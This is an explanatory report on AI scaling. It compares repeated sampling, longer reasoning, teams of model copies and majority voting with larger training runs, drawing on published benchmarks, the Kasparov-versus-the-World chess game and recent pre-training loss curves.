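The formula applies to one problem at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that using a benchmark's average score for p overstates the benefit of more attempts. In an early experiment, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to fix real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed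 58%, but they fixed only 29.6%. Reaching 56% took 250 attempts per fault, because the easy faults were fixed early and each further attempt had a much lower chance of fixing the hard ones.

The chance that a model fails every attempt at a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but improvement across a whole benchmark follows a much slower power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower improvement to a tail of problems that the model has only a tiny chance of solving on each attempt.

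Even so, repeated attempts let some weak models overtake strong ones. Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. With enough attempts, both models solved more problems than GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved with one attempt at each. The DeepSeek model fixed more of the software faults with five attempts at each than GPT-4o did with one, and its attempts cost $10.80 in total, compared with $39 for GPT-4o.

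The best model size for a given amount of inference compute depended on the task. With the same compute, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved more mathematics problems than the one with 70 billion, but the larger model nearly always did better in competitive programming. The older Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

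### Why a reliable checker matters

These results count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. A user with 10,000 answers still has to find the right one. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the smaller Llama model produced a correct answer to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when the researchers chose the most common answer, or the one rated highest by a separate scoring model, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Choosing the most common answer can't help when the model usually makes the same mistake.

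Automated tests can check code, but they miss some faults. Suppose each attempt by a weaker model is correct with probability p, and wrong but passes the tests with probability f. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability p/(p + f), however much compute it uses. With p at 1% and f at 0.5%, accuracy can't exceed 67%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would stay ahead of the weaker one at any budget.

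Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed each exercise's standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute.

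They also assigned a penalty to each faulty program, since someone might use it. With that penalty included, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the compute was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Exercises that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. These models are long out of date, but the limit applies to any model with an imperfect checker. A formal proof checker avoids the problem because it accepts only valid proofs.

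### What longer reasoning adds

Longer reasoning can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to competition mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the original model solved them. On easy problems, the best use of compute was one long series of revisions, because the first answer was often nearly right. On harder problems, it was a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, which can try a different approach. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so they used a scoring model or a vote to choose among the versions.

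Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The small model saved compute in training and could use it to answer questions. How much it had for each question depended on how heavily people would use it:

| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens | Extra inference compute per question for the small model |
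|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260× |
| 0.79 | about 63× |
| 22 | about 16× |

The small model did better on easy and medium problems when use was light. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, where extra inference compute helped very little, and was often the better choice when use was heavy. Most commercial models get heavy use, so for them this comparison favours training a larger model, except on easy questions.

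Models trained to reason at length gain more from thinking longer. With 100 times more inference compute, o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%, which Ord describes as fairly typical. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved similarly on another version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles. Ord notes that scores level off below 80% for some combinations of model, technique and benchmark, and improve at a different rate, often slower, for others.

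Any percentage score has to level off as it nears 100%. METR's time horizon has no maximum, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns from inference on that measure too, so the slowdown can't be only a result of how benchmarks report scores.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, expresses the benefit of early reasoning models as an equivalent increase in training compute. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for earlier OpenAI models. From this they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, their central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from no gain to 100-fold.

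That figure combines better training with longer answers. Using Claude models, Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to each, while Ord attributes most of it to longer answers. They differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning off, so some of the gain Ho and Berg credited to training came from longer answers. Either way, a tenfold compute-equivalent gain overstates what the developer saved, because users pay for the longer answers every time.

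Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. They were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. If a model doesn't recognise a landscape, writing more about it won't help much.

### When longer reasoning hurts

Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. They inserted irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code between the description and the question.

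Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. Prompting it to reason longer lowered its accuracy to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was probability statements and to about 80% when it was code. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant material. OpenAI's o3 had steadier accuracy, which improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code.

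DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30%, but the evidence that longer reasoning caused the fall is weaker. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer. A model may write more because it is already confused, and R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way when they set the amount of reasoning themselves.

The researchers designed these tasks to find failures, and standard arithmetic tests showed no such decline. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on plausible but irrelevant details. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this. A user can't assume that the longest answer is the best, though the results don't suggest that reasoning usually hurts.

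### How much training can inference replace?

The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, and Jones varied this search from 1 position to 512. A network trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well.

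At that rate, the whole range of search could replace at most a 200-fold increase in training. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. Jones suggests the two were so close because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search depended on how well the program played. Weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training. Near perfect play, no trade was possible, because a program needed both a well-trained network and a large search.

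For language models, the rates are similar but much less certain. Ord reviewed this early work in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and concluded that ten times more inference compute is often worth about 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. At those rates, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute takes between 100 and 10,000 times more inference compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on published models grouped by training compute. One group needed about 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a group with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

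The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so need less compute per token. Differences in training methods and data also affect the comparison, because the groups contain models from different developers and dates. The comparison supports only a rough exchange rate of ten for ten on this test.

A developer who expects people to use many attempts can also plan for them in training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues add a term for the number of attempts, k, to Chinchilla's loss formula:

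**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c**

G and c are fitted constants. For a fixed amount of inference compute, a model with a hundredth as many parameters as another can make 100 times as many attempts. The best choice is then a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues trained some models this way, and they did better than models with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters at the same inference budget. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the best ratio for a commercial model is unknown.

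### What newer models gain

The UK AI Security Institute has tested how models released between April 2025 and April 2026 use very large budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models work for millions of tokens, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit as many as 999 answers. In their main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI made these average gains over the usual budget:

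| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
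| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence that more tokens don't help, because the budget less than doubled and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens didn't help, since a 600-fold increase barely raised scores.

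These scores again count a problem as solved if any submission was correct. On most of the benchmarks, scores were lower when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 points when it wasn't told. Splitting the budget between several shorter runs worked best for questions that need only a written answer. It worked worst for tasks in which a model builds on its earlier work, probably because each new run has to repeat the early steps.

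### Can a weaker model close the gap?

A stronger model can also think longer, so a fair comparison gives both models the same number of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four Qwen3.5 models this way on a shape-packing puzzle. At 500,000 tokens, the largest model was 525 Elo points ahead of the smallest. By 50 million tokens, the smallest had gained 552 points and the largest 278. With a hundred times more tokens, the smallest model had reached about where the largest one started, but it was still about 250 points behind when both had used 50 million.

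On other tasks, extra tokens widen the gap. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every setting. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller one gained more per token on a customer-service test. The larger model generally benefited more on the harder benchmarks.

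McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern across model generations. With large budgets, newer models solved harder problems, and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. A weak model can gain a lot from a larger budget on a task where every small improvement counts, such as packing shapes, but it may use up its whole budget without scoring when only a complete solution counts.

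Whether a weaker model with a larger budget can catch up depends on the type of task. Villalobos and Atkinson gave these rough ranges for models up to GPT-4:

| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or narrow skills | 10× to 100× | about 10× |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× |
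| Tasks with cheap checking and many possible attempts, such as formal proofs and code with tests | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

Newer evidence supports the first row reasonably well, and some results fit the second. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on competition mathematics by using a scoring model to guide its search. How well this worked depended heavily on the scoring model and the problem's difficulty. The third row is realistic for formal proofs, but for code, Stroebl and colleagues' results suggest that imperfect tests will end the gains much earlier.

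No row applies when the weaker model almost never succeeds. Further training can help where more attempts can't, either by teaching the model something new or by making a very rare success common. It can also greatly reduce the inference needed for problems both models can solve. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

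## Can many copies do the work of one better model?

Many copies of a model can do the work of a better one when the job splits into independent parts. They help much less when each step builds on the last, or when every copy makes the same mistake. Unlike one model making repeated attempts, copies working as a team can divide the job and share what they find, as well as vote on an answer.

### Faster, more numerous or better

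In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could greatly surpass humans. A reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises them:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It improves by gaining members or by organising them better.
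- **Quality superintelligence** does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, just as humans do things that other animals can't.

Running more copies of a model increases collective intelligence, while training a better model increases the quality of intelligence. Bostrom thought each form of intelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a large team might design a better mind. Until then, the different forms suit different jobs.

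The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might finish only slightly sooner than one. A fast enough mind can also replace a team by doing each member's work in turn, but a team can't replace a fast mind if the steps have to happen in order.

Companies are the closest existing thing to collective superintelligence. The essay *are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute.

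### Do more researchers produce more science?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), argues that more minds are a poor substitute for better ones. In his judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. An extra decade seemed to him to contribute much more than extra people. One possible reason is that discoveries build on each other. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, however many inventors there were.

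But Yudkowsky blamed most of the problem on human limitations. People have to explain their ideas in speech, which is slow. New scientists need many years of schooling, and nobody can copy the best ones. Bureaucracies waste talent and ignore good ideas. An AI could copy a trained expert at once, so he expected AI systems to gain more from extra hardware than science gains from extra people. He was therefore warning against judging a group by its size, not predicting that copies of an AI would work together badly.

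The argument that many copies can do the work of one better model starts with the division of labour. Making a modern computer chip takes more knowledge than even a genius could learn in a lifetime, but thousands of ordinary specialists can do it together because each needs to master only a small part.

Having more people helps science in another way, because once one person discovers an idea, everyone can use it. If each person has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, a population ten times as large should make about ten times as many. Some economists use this argument to explain why technology advanced faster as the world's population grew. We can't isolate the effect in the historical record, though, because larger populations also had more trade, more books and better instruments.

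Readers of the guide debated the same question. One reader, PhilGoetz, used four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He roughly estimated that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed.

Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist said that the first prize-winning experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable experiment meant stacking graphene with another material and placing wires at exact points on it. He also doubted that science could keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s. The lists of each period's great advances may also understate progress, because they have limited room however much people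 discover.

### Kasparov against the World

Both sides can cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves. Kasparov moved every other day. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, could each recommend a reply, and voters had until the next morning to choose. Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters over the game's four months, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move.

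Kasparov won in 62 moves, but the World, as Microsoft called his opponents, played far better than its average member. Yudkowsky thinks it also played far better than its strongest individual members. Kasparov called the game "the most complex in chess history".

A much smaller group did most of the analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. They used chess programs and endgame databases.

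Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected this group to the voters. She took ideas from the board and from grandmasters, tested them and explained her recommendations in detail. At move 10 she proposed a new queen move she had found. It narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". Two grandmasters helped with later moves. Jonathan Speelman first suggested the World's 15th, and an email from Alexander Khalifman led Krush to take its 16th more seriously, according to Krush and Regan (1999) in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*. After 37 moves, The Independent's *Games* column reported that the World had accepted her team's suggestions since move 10.

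The system broke down in the endgame:

- **Move 51.** The bulletin board strongly favoured a king move, but a weaker pawn move narrowly won the vote. Some people claimed to have rigged it by voting many times. Microsoft said that was impossible, and one participant then proved otherwise by casting about 5% of the votes on a later move.
- **Move 52.** Krush's choice narrowly lost to a move backed by two other coaches, which cost the World valuable time.
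- **Move 54.** The World made a pawn move that lost by force. Analysis after the game suggested that a queen move would have drawn.
- **Move 58.** Email failures kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and voters chose a move that the board's analysts knew would lose quickly.

Yudkowsky took the result as evidence that minds combine poorly. The World lost even though, by his estimate, 5,000 voters had about 10^18 synapses (connections between brain cells), 10,000 times as many as Kasparov's 10^14. He later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's forum during the game, which let him follow his opponents' reasoning without revealing his own. Yudkowsky accepted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

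The comparison of brains was already doubtful, because most voters contributed no analysis. The game is better evidence of what a few dozen people with a good coordinator can do. They nearly held a much stronger player to a draw, and several of their late failures happened because the team couldn't get its best analysis through the vote.

A team of AI copies would avoid some of these problems. Yudkowsky notes that AIs could copy chess skill between members, so each could be as good as the best. But they would then all tend to consider the same moves, whereas the World team's best ideas came from people who saw the position differently.

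### When does a majority get it right?

Voting can turn many mediocre judgements into one very good one. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is:

**the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of [n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

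| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If each voter is usually wrong, the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. With more than two options, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes, as long as the other votes are spread across different wrong answers.

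Copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same parameters and learned from the same data. Suppose a shared misconception makes every copy wrong on 30% of questions, and each copy is right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each copy is then right about 60% of the time overall. If 101 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time, but 101 of these copies voting together are right only about 70% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that.

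Weaker links between voters also matter. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is r, then n voters are worth roughly this many independent ones:

**n/(1 + (n − 1)r)**

With a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent voters, and an unlimited number are equivalent to only ten. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right at most about three-quarters of the time. This helps explain why, in Brown and colleagues' experiment with repeated attempts, taking the most common of 10,000 answers was barely better than taking the most common of 100.

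### One agent or several?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same resources. The December 2025 version covered 180 combinations of model, team structure and test. A later version added two tests and covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results together without checking them. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. Members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The later version gives these results, with each change relative to the single agent's score:

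| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was close to zero (−0.3%), but results varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. This centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%.

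In Minecraft, a single agent made an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages about the task.

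Stronger models did better under every team structure. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent scored above about 45%, because there was less to gain and coordination took just as much work. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best team still did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. Kim and colleagues also consider the pattern less certain after accounting for having only six tests. They used only 20 problems each for software and command-line work.

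In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the research, Kim and Liu (2026) conclude that better models increase the need for well-designed teams. The threshold suggests that better models reduce that need for any fixed task, because they are more likely to complete the task alone. Both can be true if people give better models harder tasks.

The summary also says that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold. That figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, but independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as the single agent.

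The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, but they also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team. The two had nearly the same success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Part of the gain in financial analysis may therefore have come from extra compute.

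Comparisons at equal budgets show only whether a team is the best way to use a given amount of compute. Forecasters also need to know whether someone with spare chips would gain anything by running more copies, even inefficiently.

### What happens in larger teams?

Larger teams of agents spend a greater share of their work communicating. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Their fitted curve implies about 157 turns for a team of ten. They also tested teams of up to nine agents on web research, and the best size depended on the model and the team's structure. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Centralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

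*What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Hidenori Tanaka and Liza Pavlova of NTT Research with groups of up to 128 agents. Each agent saw a small piece of a country's flag, and the group had to identify the flag by talking. Accuracy rose with group size up to about 16 agents and then fell, even though each new agent brought more information. In a group of 64 looking at the French flag, some agents settled on France and others on Peru, and neither side changed its answer.

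Pavlova attributes the split to the group's structure, in which each agent could hear from only a few others. A coordinator that heard from every agent might move the peak. The game also favours teams by design, since an agent shown the whole flag wouldn't need the others. It measures how well agents pool scattered information, which is only part of what a research team does.

Teams that mixed different models did better in the flag game than teams of only the newest model. The model worst at seeing the flag was the best at combining the others' reports. As Tanaka put it, "Voting only works if the population is diverse." Kim and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing models in web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points above, mostly because of their stronger member. Variety seems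 to help when models have different strengths that the task needs, but it doesn't make up for weak members.

Some of the benefit of a team of agents comes from specialized instructions, which a single agent can also use. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that picks from a library of skills. The single agent came close to the teams' performance while using far fewer tokens and less time. This stopped working well once the library passed a certain size, especially if some skills were easy to confuse, though sorting the skills into groups helped.

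Research mathematics should suit teams well, because different agents can try to prove different steps and a computer can check the results. But a proof produced by a team doesn't show how much working as a team helped. A fair test would compare the team with a single agent that uses the same model and the same total compute.

In similar comparisons on other tasks, using a stronger model has improved results more consistently than adding agents. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better in every agent structure, while adding agents helped greatly on one kind of task, slightly on three and not at all on two.

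### The cost of working in parallel

Economists often describe the loss from parallel work with a simple formula:

**I = c × R^λ**

I is the number of new ideas per year, R is the number of researchers and c is the output of one researcher working alone. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how output grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time communicating or take on less promising projects.

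| λ | Output from 10 times the researchers | Output from 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 10× |
| 0.75 | 5.6× | 32× | 22× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.25 | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10,000× |

If λ is 0.5, for example, a laboratory that goes from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 gets only ten times as many ideas. A better model that made each researcher ten times as productive would raise c tenfold and have the same effect without extra copies. If the better model could find ideas that the weaker one never would, no number of copies of the weaker model could match it.

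The formula also implies that a few fast copies can produce more than many copies at normal speed. Suppose a company's chips can run either 100 copies at normal speed or ten copies at ten times normal speed. With λ at 0.5, the 100 copies produce ten times as much as one normal copy. The ten fast copies produce about 32 times as much, as long as output rises in proportion to speed. That condition is plausible in mathematics but not in fields that wait for equipment. Yudkowsky gives the example of astronomers, who would still be limited by telescope time if they thought twice as fast.

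Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development depend on λ, which is hard to measure. If science has ten times as many researchers as before but progresses at the same rate, λ might be near zero, or the extra researchers might help a lot while the remaining problems get harder. Economists usually include a separate term for growing difficulty, but they have little data from the history of science for telling the two effects apart.

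A value estimated from human researchers might not apply to AI copies either. Copies need no schooling and can share long notes quickly, which should raise λ, but they also start with the same ideas and blind spots, which should lower it. The formula is also wrong for some teams. Under the formula, any positive λ means that output rises as the group grows, but in the flag game, each agent added after about the 16th tended to make the group less accurate.

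## What have the largest training runs returned, and are returns diminishing?

Larger training runs have kept producing better models, but progress between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In 2026, base models, which have had only pre-training, began to improve quickly again. Both more compute and better methods contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did. Returns are diminishing in the sense that each further improvement of the same size in loss or benchmark scores takes several times more compute than the last. However, the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown much faster than those scores.

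### GPT-4.5 and the claim that scaling had stalled

Until 2025, each main GPT release used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward*, some researchers were saying by late 2024 that this approach no longer brought the gains it once had. They included Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's early work on scaling.

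GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025. It was a very large model, and many people found it disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed in August. Staying on the old trend would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute than it did for GPT-4.5. New Scientist took the model's modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

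GPT-5 is poor evidence about scale, because OpenAI didn't scale up its pre-training. You estimates that the company had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. That run would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which the company also needed to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost.

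OpenAI could in principle have applied the same reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and that good training tasks take time to design and collect. OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic in coding, so it applied more reinforcement learning to a smaller model instead.

The disappointment also came partly from what people compared GPT-5 with. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that critics compared it with rivals only a few months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older models. On one combination of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Releases had also become more frequent, which makes each step look small even if the yearly gain is large. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had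 led for much more than three months.

Grok 4 is better evidence for the sceptics. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI relied on brute force while its rivals were improving their algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 shows that a large run can't make up for weaker methods, but it doesn't show what the same run would have achieved with the best methods of the time.

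Developers returned to larger models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a model family above Opus, previously the company's largest. Anthropic restricted access because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

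### Thirteen models on one piece of code

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a rare record of pre-training progress inside a leading company. The paper, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on part of its codebase that it keeps out of training. According to Weights & Biases, it had already relied on internal text of this kind to judge GPT-4.5, because models may have seen public benchmark questions during training.

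The table lists the values that OpenAI and others have stated in words. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Base model | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft), close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 2.3 |
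| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from a dip at GPT-4.5. It then fell a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for OpenAI's next internal model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses over time for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, even without counting the internal model. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and about 11 months at the second.

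The second line covers less than a year of releases, so its slope could change a good deal as more models appear. But the chart contradicts the claim that pre-training had stopped working. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pre-training was still productive but had become boring, since reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention.

### Is the sudden fall real?

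The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

Mowshowitz also mentions a problem with the early part of the chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text contains. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 910, and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens. The loss is 0.91. If the new tokenizer splits it into only 900, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01. GPT-4o may therefore have improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart suggests. OpenAI made this change in 2024, so it can't explain a fall in 2026.

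The use of code as the test text also matters. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data made code a poor test of their general ability. Recent models could have a milder version of this problem. If developers have added more code to the training data, loss on code will have fallen faster than loss on ordinary writing.

In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's pre-training losses, which also fall over time. (Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.) Anthropic and OpenAI use different test text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Microsoft made its MAI-2 base model comparable with OpenAI's models by testing it on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer. It also suggests measuring error per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer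 divides the text.

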